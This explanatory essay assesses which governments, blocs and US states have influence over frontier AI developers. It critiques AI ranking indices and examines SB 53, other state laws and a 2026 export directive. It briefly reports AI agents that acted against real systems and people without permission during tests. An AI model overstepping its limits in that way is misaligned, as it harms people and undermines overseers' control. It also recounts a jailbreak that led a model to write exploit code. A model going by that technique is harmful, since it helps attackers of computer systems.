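# Which countries matter most for reducing catastrophic risk from AI

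## What it means for a country to matter

Governments differ greatly in what they can do about the danger from advanced AI. A few have legal power over the companies that build it. Others control a step in making the chips or a market where the companies want to sell, and most can do little more than speak at international meetings. These differences matter because money and people are limited. A foundation may have to choose between funding a policy institute in Washington and one in Brussels, a campaign group has to decide whether its next employee goes to Ottawa or Tokyo, and a graduate who wants to work on AI policy has to start somewhere. Companies in the United States and China build most of the leading models, but the risks are global, as Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) note in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. A decision to work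 only where the companies are therefore needs to be justified.

### Frontier AI and the routes to catastrophe

A general-purpose AI model is a program that can do many kinds of task, from writing software to answering questions about chemistry. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability yet reached, and a frontier developer is a company that trains them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Training takes compute, a word used both for the chips and data centres that do the calculation and for the amount of calculation they do.

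Lawmakers need a more precise definition than "at or near the highest capability". California's Senate Bill 53 defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations (AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025). Schwab and colleagues use the same threshold to classify countries. Outside estimates of training compute put Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada below it in July 2026, so both countries count as middle powers, which are states or blocs that host no frontier developer but have influence through their market, industry, rules or diplomacy.

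Catastrophic risk here means the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, lasting loss of human control, or extinction. California's statute uses the phrase for much smaller events, starting at a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

Loss of control is one of several ways AI could lead to catastrophe. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. Small versions of the problem already occur. In July 2026, two frontier developers and the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, published accounts of AI agents that had acted against real systems and people without permission during tests. Schwab and colleagues report that the institute counted nineteen such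 events in ten test runs.

The more familiar worry is misuse, where someone deliberately uses a model to cause harm, such as by making a biological weapon or attacking a power grid. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices real help with making a biological weapon.

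Their report has no separate chapter on conflict between states, but Leicht explains in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* how AI could cause it. When a strategic technology spreads unevenly, one side may attack because it believes it is temporarily ahead or fears losing its chance. Rivalry also makes the other dangers worse if it leads competitors to gradually cut their safety precautions.

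### From work in a country to a change in risk

Hiring someone to campaign in a capital city reduces catastrophic risk only if their work changes government policy, the new policy changes what frontier developers do, and those changes make a catastrophe less likely. These effects multiply, so a government contributes almost nothing along this path if it agrees to every proposal but has no influence over any developer, or if it is powerful but never changes its policies.

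ControlAI, a campaign group that wants an international ban on superintelligent AI, describes its own version of the chain in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* (Miotti, Amadori and Alfour, 2026). In its plan, staff brief lawmakers and advertise to the public, lawmakers and voters press the executive branch, and enough governments then join to negotiate and enforce a ban. In Canada, one employee with no earlier policy experience briefed 89 lawmakers in about half a year, and ControlAI credits that work with prompting several parliamentary hearings on the risks of AI. That is a lot for one salary, but a hearing is not yet a policy, and because Canada hosts no frontier developer, a Canadian policy would still have to influence decisions in Washington or Beijing.

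A country's influence can be direct or indirect. It has direct influence if it has legal or physical power over frontier developers or the compute they need. The clearest case is the US federal government, which has jurisdiction over the best-known AI companies and key parts of the chip supply chain. 80,000 Hours expects it to be the most consequential regulator of AI in the world (*AI policy in the US government*, 2026). Indirect influence is the power to change what another government or a foreign company does, so it depends on at least one more actor, who can refuse. 80,000 Hours suggests a similar test for job-seekers considering a particular office, which is whether the office controls money or rules itself or can reliably sway the people who do (*The US AI policy landscape*, 2025).

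Torges (2019), in *How Europe might matter for AI governance*, drew the same distinction for Europe and thought direct influence the more important kind. Two of his examples show where the boundary blurs. He counted EU rules for foreign companies as direct, since a company that operates in Europe must obey European law. That is right for what the company does in Europe. Whether it also trains its models differently in California is its own decision, and it could instead leave the market or sell a separate version there, so over training the EU's influence is indirect. (Leicht replies that separate versions are not feasible, which would make a rule for market entry a rule for development in all but name.)

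The other example is DeepMind, which is based in London and owned by the American company Alphabet. Torges did not know what the British government could legally make DeepMind do, and left open whether the government's influence would be "quite significant or barely relevant". Two recent classifications fit the second possibility better. 80,000 Hours lists Google DeepMind among the companies under US jurisdiction, and Schwab and colleagues put the United Kingdom among the middle powers.

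A government that cannot regulate the models can still pay for defences against people who misuse them. Leicht thinks middle powers should focus on this, partly because criminals and terrorists may target rich, poorly prepared countries first. Almost any country therefore matters somewhat, even without influence over developers, but how much depends on the danger. Better biosecurity, for example, helps against a terrorist using a chatbot but probably does far less against a system that has escaped its developer's control.

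### Three questions that people confuse

A country may have a lot of AI without its government having a lot of influence. Even if the government does have that influence, the country may not be where the next employee should go.

Published rankings mostly measure which country has the most AI. Many combine indicators such as investment, research papers and talent into one score. A high score does not necessarily mean that a country has influence over catastrophic risk. Torges considered the size of the EU's economy, one of the largest in the world, as a general reason to expect Europe to matter. He gave it little weight because a closer look at who was developing AI favoured China.

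The countries with the most influence are not necessarily those where additional work achieves most. China hosts frontier developers and its government has direct power over them, yet ControlAI does not put it among its priorities. The group concentrates on the G7, seven large, rich democracies, because it considers them the most powerful countries that it is confident people can influence democratically. That is a reasonable choice for a group that works by persuading lawmakers and voters, but it is weak evidence of how much China matters.

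The value of extra work in a country differs from the country's influence mostly because of tractability and neglectedness. Tractability is how much a government's policy changes in response to a given amount of additional work. Neglectedness is how little money and labour already go to a problem or place. Where few people work, easy opportunities are more likely to remain.

ControlAI's own figures roughly illustrate the difference. With about one staff member in the United States, it briefed 18 members of Congress in person and met with more than 90 congressional offices in five months. Its only employee in Canada briefed 89 lawmakers over a slightly longer period, and in one February held more meetings with representatives than any corporate lobbyist or other advocate. Access to elected politicians took less staff time in Ottawa. But access is a weak proxy for tractability, which is defined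 in terms of policy change, and these figures don't measure that.

A place that matters may also be a lower priority for further work if it already gets enough attention. Aird (2022), in *Reasons why EU laws/policies might be important for AI outcomes*, listed several reasons EU law could affect the course of AI, but added that the EU was probably already getting enough attention. Aird also distinguished the importance of EU laws from the value of working on them. Someone working on a law in Brussels may gain skills and contacts useful elsewhere, even if the law changes nothing.

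For an individual, the answer also depends on nationality. Most jobs in the US federal government require American citizenship. *AI governance career paths for Europeans*, published under a pseudonym in 2020, would almost always recommend a career in a country's foreign policy only to that country's nationals, so it would not recommend the German foreign service to a Dane. Torges thought this kind of personal fit was the best reason to work on Europe, and found the more general reasons fairly weak. A Dane can therefore be right to work in Brussels even if they believe Washington matters far more.

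### States, countries and blocs

"Country" is often the wrong word for what is being compared, because governments below the national level sometimes have the power to bind frontier developers. Under California's Senate Bill 53, frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, and those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. Few national governments impose comparable duties. Across the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, only 22 percent of the relevant provisions were in binding law, and none outside the EU imposed a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models.

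American states also move faster than the federal government, and 80,000 Hours finds less competition for jobs there. It names California, New York, Texas, Florida and Washington as the most promising states. But Congress could override state law, so the value of a state-level job depends partly on federal decisions.

In Europe, whether to focus on the EU or on individual countries depends on the policy instrument. The EU writes the rules for its common market, so anyone who wants to change those rules has to deal with the bloc. But Torges judged that France, Germany and the United Kingdom each had more influence than the EU in most international bodies. Schwab and colleagues map the EU alongside France and Germany rather than choosing between them, and include subnational units such as Dubai and the Australian state of New South Wales.

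Small countries may also matter. Aird had heard it argued that Singapore could be surprisingly important because China often copies its laws, but gave no evidence for this.

### How the debate developed

The question was first discussed at length on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for discussing how to do the most good with limited time and money. When Torges wrote there in 2019, people concerned about the long-term effects of AI focused mainly on the United States and China. Aird later kept a reading list, *Collection of work on 'Should you focus on the EU'*, last updated in January 2023. Nine of its fourteen entries date from 2022, when the EU institutions were negotiating the AI Act, the bloc's general law on AI.

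Much of that discussion was about whether European rules would spread abroad, especially through the Brussels effect, in which firms or other governments adopt EU rules outside the EU. Europe could also matter if a European company became a leading AI developer. Aird thought influence abroad was the right focus, but had seen no careful analysis of the chance that Europe would host one of, say, three to ten important developers. By Schwab and colleagues' criterion, Europe still hosted none in July 2026, so those who based the case for Europe on influence abroad have been right so far.

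The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, and in 2025 and 2026 the argument widened from Europe to middle powers in general. Leicht holds that these countries cannot steer AI development in the United States or China, because no US administration will let foreigners dictate what American companies build. He adds that trying does damage, because safety advocates in Washington now have to defend themselves against the charge of importing European regulation. If he is right, some work in middle powers increases risk rather than merely failing to reduce it. He bases this on his reading of the politics and does not measure the damage.

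His alternative is work on how AI gets used. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026), which he co-wrote, makes the economic case for this, arguing that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their own governments and economies.

ControlAI takes nearly the opposite view. With Conjecture, another AI safety organisation, it produced a paper that Amadori summarises as recommendations for how middle powers could form a binding agreement and prevent the development of superintelligence. Leicht praises the paper's honesty about what this would take, but calls the plan an impossible sell because any member would gain a great deal by defecting.

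Other proposals fall in between. Under a plan that the research organisation Forethought published in 2026, middle powers would keep as much economic and military leverage as they can, and use it to make sure that any superintelligence refuses to help the United States or China disempower them. Leicht's position partly overlaps with this. *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* (2026), an interview recorded in June, covers sources of strength that become more valuable as AI does, including chipmaking and the lithography machines of the Dutch company ASML. He also allows that middle powers in a strong position might one day affect AI development again. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), from September, proposes more modestly that middle powers build enough capacity at home to preserve a choice between American and Chinese AI, without trying to match either country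 in every area.

The forum writers wanted to know where a person could do the most to reduce a danger to the whole world. Much of the newer writing is about how a middle power can protect itself, which a policy can do well without reducing the global risk. A funder who wants to reduce catastrophic risk has to check which aim a recommendation serves before acting on it.

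## How published indices rank countries

Several organisations publish rankings of countries on AI, and governments use them when they set budgets. The United States comes first in most of them. Whether a ranking helps with catastrophic risk depends on which indicators its publisher included.

### Building a composite index

Most of these tables are composite indices. To make one, a publisher picks some indicators, converts them to a common scale, decides how much each should count, and adds them up. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure for Stanford University's ranking.

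The conversion is necessary because nobody can add a number of patents to a sum of money. Stanford's method gives the lowest country on each indicator 0 and the highest 100, and places the others in proportion:

scaled score = 100 × (country's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

The publisher then calculates a weighted average by multiplying each scaled score by its weight, adding the results and dividing by the sum of the weights. Stanford does this twice, first within groups of indicators called pillars and then across the pillars.

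Suppose an index covers three invented countries and has two indicators, the number of AI researchers and yearly investment in AI.

| Country | Researchers | Investment | Researchers, scaled | Investment, scaled | Score if researchers count 70% | Score if investment counts 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ardia | 50,000 | $2 billion | 100 | 0 | 70 | 30 |
| Belmora | 30,000 | $6 billion | 50 | 40 | 47 | 43 |
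| Corvia | 10,000 | $12 billion | 0 | 100 | 30 | 70 |

Ardia leads if researchers count for 70 percent of the score, but the order reverses completely if investment counts for 70 percent.

The choice of which countries to include can also change the ranking. If the index adds a fourth country with 90,000 researchers and $5 billion of investment, the top of the researcher scale rises. Ardia's scaled score for researchers falls from 100 to 50, and Belmora's from 50 to 25. With a 70 percent weight on researchers, Corvia then overtakes Belmora by 30 points to 29.5. The United States can have this effect in real indices because its large lead on many indicators pushes other countries towards the bottom of the scale, where small differences determine their order.

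Weights matter much less when the indicators rank countries similarly. NIPFP, a research institute under India's finance ministry, built an AI index from three equally weighted components, including patents and investment. It got nearly the same ranking when it used principal component analysis, a statistical method that sets weights according to how the components vary together. Countries with many patents also tend to attract investment, so an index of AI activity may not depend much on its weights. But a country can have plenty of both and no legal authority over any frontier developer, so adding such authority to the index would probably make its weights matter more.

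Adding scores also lets a country offset a zero on one measure with high scores on others. For example, an imaginary country, Dovania, might score 90 for talent, 90 for money and 0 for authority over frontier developers, while another, Estria, scores 50 on all three. With equal weights, Dovania averages 60 and Estria averages 50. Multiplying the scores as fractions gives Dovania 0.9 × 0.9 × 0 = 0 and Estria 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. Multiplication fits this problem better because Dovania's talent and money do not let it stop a developer from doing anything.

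Multiplying scores also causes problems, because Stanford's kind of scaling always gives the lowest country on each measure a zero. Corvia has the fewest researchers, so its total would be zero even though it has 10,000 of them. Multiplying makes sense only if a zero means that a country has none of the thing measured. A zero for legal authority may also understate the influence of a country that can affect developers in another way, such as by making parts for their chips. A sensible calculation would multiply the scores for the steps along each route of influence and then add the results.

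### Indices of AI capacity

The Global AI Index, which Tortoise Media started and the *Observer* now publishes, measures investment, innovation and implementation. The latest edition is the sixth, from 2025. Taiwan News reports that it covers 93 countries with 108 indicators, and that its top ten are the United States, China, Singapore, the United Kingdom, South Korea, France, Israel, Canada, Germany and the United Arab Emirates. WITSA, an industry alliance, uses the same name for a separate ranking of 128 economies, *The Global AI Index 2026, a Diagnostic of the AI Ecosystem Development* (2026).

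Singapore's third place owes a lot to how the Global AI Index is calculated. Puerta Pereira (2025) explains in *The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes* that the 2024 edition combined "scale", the absolute amount of AI capacity in a country, with "intensity", the amount relative to its population or economy. The total score was a weighted sum of scores for seven areas, such as talent, infrastructure and research. The publisher consulted experts about the weights for an earlier edition, according to HIIT's *Finland is going up in the Global AI Index*. Comland's *Global AI Index 2025* (2025), a company's summary of the latest results, also lists intensity among Singapore's strengths.

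Rewarding intensity is fair when comparing how well governments use their resources. But intensity is a poor guide to a country's importance for reducing catastrophic risk, because having more AI engineers per inhabitant does not give a government more power over a developer in California.

By contrast, the index ranks Taiwan too low. It comes 16th, although its company TSMC dominates the manufacture of the most advanced chips. Taiwan News reports that it ranks 7th for infrastructure but 30th for its commercial ecosystem and 33rd for talent. A shortage of AI start-ups is an economic weakness for Taiwan, but it does not affect whether a frontier developer can get chips without TSMC.

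The index also doesn't rank the EU as a bloc. Chatham House, a British policy institute, lists countries with their 2024 ranks in a paper on middle powers and puts a dash next to the European Union.

Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool measures what Fattorini and colleagues call "vibrancy", the level of activity, development and impact of AI within a country. Their 2024 paper covers 36 countries with 42 indicators in eight pillars. Four senior members of the team each proposed weights, and the tool uses the median. The team considered education and responsible AI relatively important but gave both a lower weight because the data covered too few countries. The weights therefore partly reflect how easy a topic is to measure. Where a country has no figure for an indicator, the team fills in the median of the other countries.

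*The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025) is the latest release and uses data up to 2024. Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub* lists its scores as 78.60 for the United States, 36.95 for China, 21.59 for India, 17.24 for South Korea and 16.64 for the United Kingdom.

Those lower places can change between releases, even for the same year. The 2024 release ranked the United Kingdom third and India fourth for 2023 (Campus Technology, *United States Leads in Stanford HAI Global AI Ranking*, 2024), while the 2025 release ranks them sixth and seventh for that year. Stanford reduced and revised its set of indicators between the two releases, which probably explains the United Kingdom's three-place drop.

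Stanford HAI's *Global AI Vibrancy Tool* lets users adjust the weight of every pillar and indicator, but reweighting can't add factors that the tool doesn't measure. Its policy pillar covers the number of AI laws passed, mentions of AI in legislative proceedings and whether the country has a national AI strategy. Each law adds one to the count, whether it binds a frontier developer or concerns AI in schools. The indicators closest to direct influence are the numbers of notable models and foundation models that each country produces, and neither isolates frontier models.

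The Global AI Innovation Index, which the Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China produces with Peking University, also ranks the United States first and China second. According to 刘 (2026), *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布*, the 2026 edition scores 46 countries on 41 indicators and gives the United States 78.44 points and China 60.49. China's score is 77 percent of the American score in this index, compared with 47 percent in Stanford's latest release. The scales differ, so the two percentages are only roughly comparable, and Stanford's team acknowledges that its data may miss part of China's AI ecosystem. Still, the indices give very different impressions of how close China is to the United States, and examining the models and compute directly is a better way to judge.

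Even the American lead depends on what an index measures. Fierce Network's *The FNTV 2026 Global AI Economy Index* (2026), an opinion piece in the trade press, ranks countries by how well they use AI in factories, ports, power systems and similar settings. China ranks first, followed by South Korea, Sweden, Singapore and Finland, and the United States is not in the top eight.

Levy Yeyati (2025), in *Are we ready for AI?*, compared seven AI indices and found that their scores correlate at 0.33 on average, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Tortoise's index and Stanford's correlate at 0.88, which makes sense because both measure capacity. Stanford's and the International Monetary Fund's index of preparedness for AI correlate at only 0.32. The gap between a country's best and worst rank is 4 places for the United States, 12 for the United Kingdom, 31 for China and 61 for India. Levy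 Yeyati notes that some of this variation comes from differences in the indices' dates and in which countries they cover. He also warns that governments publish strategies and chase patents to climb the rankings, which would raise a country's score without making it more powerful.

The capacity indices rank the top two countries about right for catastrophic risk, because the United States and China are also where the frontier developers are. This is partly luck, since the indices would be much the same if neither government had any legal power over those companies. Below second place, the indices are of little use. India is third in Stanford's ranking and 17th in the *Observer*'s, but neither position helps a funder judge what the Indian government could make a frontier developer do.

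### An index of preparedness

*Global Index for AI Safety* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, February 2025), from a team in Beijing, scores 40 countries on how ready they are to deal with safety problems from AI. The United States leads with 76.0 points, followed by the United Kingdom with 74.6, China with 72.7, South Korea with 70.3 and Japan with 66.6.

The index has six pillars:

- the country's cybersecurity and its record of AI incidents
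- national AI safety institutions
- laws and technical frameworks
- research on AI safety
- participation in international activities
- planning for existential risk

Zeng and colleagues do not state how much each pillar counts towards the total.

A country can score well on several of these without having any power over a developer. The participation pillar draws on ten activities, including signing the declarations from the AI safety summits. The law listed for the United States is S.754, a 2015 bill about sharing information on cyber threats. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that most of the laws they found deal mainly with cybersecurity and information security. The index is also too old to include California's Senate Bill 53, which binds frontier developers.

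Argentina ranks 13th, ahead of Italy, India and Switzerland, even though it took part in none of the ten activities and has no entry under laws or frameworks. It probably ranks this high because it has a national institution, the Artificial Intelligence Unit for Security, which the government announced as a tool against cybercrime.

The existential-risk pillar, which should be the most relevant one, cannot distinguish 37 of the 40 countries from one another. Government planning for existential risk makes up 60 percent of the pillar, and Zeng and colleagues found no such planning in any country, so every country scores zero on that part. The other 40 percent uses grades that the Future of Life Institute, a campaign and research organisation, gave companies for their existential safety strategies in 2024. The graded companies come from only three countries, and the best grade was a D+, for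 Anthropic.

It also counts Google DeepMind's D grade toward the United Kingdom's score, although the company's owner is American. A more basic problem is that a company's grade is a poor measure of its government's position. A reckless developer lowers its home country's score, but that country's government matters more for catastrophic risk than the government of a country with no developer.

Preparedness is still useful, because a country with a competent safety institute may be better at spotting misuse at home and has officials who will understand a proposal about frontier models. A high score is therefore weak evidence of tractability, but it doesn't show that the policy would affect a developer.

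### Indices of sovereignty

Some newer work looks at dependence instead. *Visions of Sovereign AI* (Mulani with Joshua Brause, 2026) profiles 12 countries and blocs for Augur, an organisation that studies the AI supply chain. It covers energy, compute, chips, data, models and critical minerals. It assesses each country's autonomy (control over AI capabilities) and resilience (the ability to keep them going through a shock).

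The resulting ranking classifies the United States and China as "fully sovereign" and South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as partially sovereign. The EU and the United Kingdom are starting to reduce their dependence, and Israel, Singapore and Australia remain largely dependent.

This measure is closer to leverage than anything in the capacity indices because it includes chokepoints, the steps in a supply chain that only one or a few suppliers can perform. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips, so the Netherlands does much better here than Singapore and Israel, which both rank above it in the Global AI Index.

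But a sovereign country is protected from other countries and does not necessarily have leverage over them. A country that made all its own chips for a small domestic AI industry would be highly sovereign but have no leverage over OpenAI. Taiwan is missing from the twelve countries, even though Mulani names TSMC's dominance as one of the system's chokepoints. "Fully sovereign" is also too strong for the United States, whose developers need both TSMC and ASML, and Mulani acknowledges that no single nation can escape these interdependencies. The recommendations aim to keep partner countries on American technology rather than to reduce catastrophic risk.

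*The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), counts government-backed projects outside the United States and China and gives no overall score. Each project must have an explicit link to national strategic interests and material public investment in domestic compute, models or data. CNAS launched the index in April 2026 and updated it in August. The August version has 184 projects in 67 countries, and 41 of the projects date from the first half of 2026, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). India has the most, with 11.

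A count like this gives every project the same weight, whatever its size. Abu Dhabi's sovereign cloud, with a budget of $3.54 billion, and a University of Cape Town computing initiative, with a grant of about $4.2 million, each count as one project. Ranking countries by disclosed investment gives quite a different order, with the United Arab Emirates and Japan accounting for nearly two-thirds of the total.

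The projects are better evidence of American leverage than of leverage held by the countries that pay for them. More than three-fifths have a disclosed foreign partner, and in four-fifths of those cases at least one partner is American. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45 percent of the infrastructure projects. The share with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31 to 37 percent between the April and August versions, so dependence may be easing a little, though some of these projects could have undisclosed partners. About 40 percent of the model projects now train a model from scratch, and CNAS judges that all of these models are far behind the frontier.

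### The missing index

The table sets nine places side by side. Ranks for the *Observer*, Stanford and the safety index come from their 2025 editions.

| Place | *Observer* | Stanford | Safety index | Augur's tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 1 | 1 | Fully sovereign |
| China | 2 | 2 | 3 | Fully sovereign |
| Singapore | 3 | Outside top 5 | 6 | Largely dependent |
| United Kingdom | 4 | 5 | 2 | Starting to reduce dependence |
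| South Korea | 5 | 4 | 4 | Partially sovereign |
| Israel | 7 | Outside top 5 | 23 | Largely dependent |
| Netherlands | 13 | Outside top 5 | 12 | Partially sovereign |
| Taiwan | 16 | Outside top 5 | Not covered | Not covered |
| India | 17 | 3 | 15 | Not covered |

None of these indices weights its indicators by their relevance to catastrophic risk, and neither do any of the nine that Puerta Pereira surveyed, which include Tortoise's and Stanford's. The others have different purposes. Oxford Insights' index, for example, measures how ready governments are to use AI in public services, and the AI and Democratic Values Index scores countries on 12 questions, on topics such as whether they have endorsed international AI principles.

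An index for catastrophic risk would need to measure a government's legal authority over frontier developers, its control over their compute, the value of its market to them, and its willingness to use any of these. Some of this data already exists. Researchers publish estimates of each country's share of AI compute, and Schwab and colleagues have mapped the legal provisions of each of twenty middle powers, but not those of the United States or China.

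Authority is the hardest factor to score, because a government that could halt a training run but has never tried looks much the same in the data as one that couldn't. Someone would have to read the statutes and judge what a court or a company would accept, and two careful people might score the same country very differently. If the factors are multiplied together, that one judgement could move a country from near the top of the table to the bottom. Examining each form of power separately is therefore more informative than combining them into one score.

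## Legal authority over frontier developers in the United States

The US federal government has legal authority over more leading frontier developers than any other government. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) gives Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok as examples of the largest and most capable models, and all four come from American companies. Meta, another American company, also trains large models.

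A developer's home country matters because governments can most easily enforce orders against people and property on their own territory. They can demand documents, set conditions on a release or forbid it, and if the company refuses, courts can fine it or seize its assets. A foreign government can usually enforce its orders only against a local branch, which the company can close. A developer would have to move its researchers, data centres and owners to escape American law.

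### Who holds which powers

The Commerce Department has used the strongest power so far, which is export controls. Its Bureau of Industry and Security runs these controls, which restrict the goods (including AI chips), software and technology that foreigners may receive. The department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models before release, but developers take part voluntarily.

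The Defense Department has influence as a customer. Earlier in 2026 it labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Agencies with no particular responsibility for AI matter too. Anthropic had just filed with the financial regulator to go public, and Bove thinks open hostility with the administration could have hindered the share sale.

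Congress can write rules for every developer, summon executives to testify and override state laws. It has not passed a law on the catastrophic risks of frontier models. Courts can cancel agency orders that go beyond what Congress has authorised, and they can limit the president. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. States can regulate developers that do business with their residents, unless federal law prevents it.

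### The June 2026 directive

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defending computer systems.

On the Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies it as an "is-informed letter", a notice telling one company that it needs a licence for particular exports.

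The order did not bar Americans from using the models, but it took effect immediately. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy.

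The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The concern turned out to come from a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. They had prompted Fable to find several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic repeated the exercise, all eight other models it tried could write the same exploit, including a Chinese model, Kimi K2.7, and Anthropic's own much weaker Haiku 4.5.

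If that is right, the government withdrew a model over something that other available models could already do. Anthropic had an interest in reaching this conclusion, although it says CAISI tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. Government testers had spent weeks examining Fable's safeguards before the launch, so the department could have raised its concerns earlier if the testers had found the problem.

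The standoff ended in two stages. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Mythos to go to "certain trusted partners", in a letter that Fortune (2026) quotes. These partners were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, 18 days after imposing it, and Fable returned worldwide the next day.

Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government early access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with staff and compute for testing them. DW reports that Lutnick tied the lifting of the controls to commitments by Anthropic, including one to proactively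 look for and address security risks. No statute required Anthropic to train the classifier or make these commitments.

The directive also seems to have affected a company that did not receive it. On the day of the partial clearance, another developer limited the launch of its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request, according to Mayer Brown. It may have complied because it feared receiving a directive too. Companies do not always comply without that threat. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had reportedly resisted a request to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

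The legal basis for all this was uncertain. The department relied on a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a regulation about exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown finds several parts of the argument new:

- The department treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, whereas an earlier rule had covered only model weights, the trained parameters.
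- It treated using a model over the internet as an export. In three published opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had taken the opposite view of cloud software.
- It applied a rule about particular countries to every foreigner in the world.

Congress was also considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought the department lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, partly on the ground that it exceeded the department's authority. The customer might have had a good case, but Anthropic began removing access on the day the letter arrived, and courts rarely act that quickly. A government that is willing to lose in court can therefore still stop a release before a judge rules.

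The directive is strong evidence that the government can control who uses a model, but weaker evidence that it can control how companies build one. American employees could keep working with both models, and the directive did not stop Anthropic from training a successor. It would have done little about a model that escaped its developer's control during internal testing, except perhaps by slowing research that depended on foreign staff.

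### What the state laws require

Three states have laws aimed specifically at frontier developers. All three require transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. California's Senate Bill 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has a much shorter deadline for reporting incidents than California's, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

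The table compares them with the FRONTIER Act, the leading federal bill, as the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes it.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | In force from January 2027 | In force from January 2027 | Bill in the House |
| Who must publish a safety plan | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Large frontier developers | Frontier developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months |
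| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Required | Required |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly from 2028 | Yearly |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation | Capped | $1 million per violation per day |

The choice of threshold affects which developers must publish a safety plan. A developer with $100 million in yearly revenue that has spent $2 billion on AI over three years would have to publish one under the federal bill, but not under California law, because its revenue is too low. A developer with no revenue would be exempt under both, however dangerous its model, unless it belonged to a larger company whose revenue counted.

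The states' fines are tiny for the largest companies. A $1 million penalty is about a millionth of Anthropic's $965 billion valuation in May 2026. The state laws therefore depend more on embarrassment, whistleblowers and the risk of lawsuits than on fines. The federal bill's daily penalty could reach $365 million a year for a single violation, which would matter even to a large company.

A more serious weakness is that the duties the three laws share are mostly about disclosure. They give outsiders a better chance of discovering a careless developer, and they penalise violations. But they do not let an official halt a training run, and a developer can comply by publishing a weak plan and following it. The Illinois audits should make it harder for a company to ignore its plan, but an auditor who checks only compliance would still approve a weak plan.

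### California as a jurisdiction in its own right

A ranking of jurisdictions should list California separately. Its law, SB 53, already binds the companies that matter most and has influenced other lawmakers. The FRONTIER Act uses the same compute threshold as SB 53 to define a frontier model, and nearly the same cut-offs to define catastrophic risk. IAPP describes an earlier draft of the bill as a way to make the states' approach national.

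California's power over frontier developers does not depend much on their being based there. New York and Illinois impose similar duties on the same companies, most of which have their headquarters elsewhere. A developer that left California would still have to follow the state's rules if it wanted to sell there. Hosting developers probably makes enforcement easier and gives the state lawmakers who know the industry.

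California has not always been willing to use its power. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter predecessor to SB 53. It would have prohibited developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

It makes sense to rank California below the federal government and above most countries. The state cannot control exports, and Congress can remove its authority over catastrophic risk with a single statute. Until that happens, an adviser to a California state senator may have more direct influence over OpenAI than an adviser to a European prime minister.

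### Federal attempts to override the states

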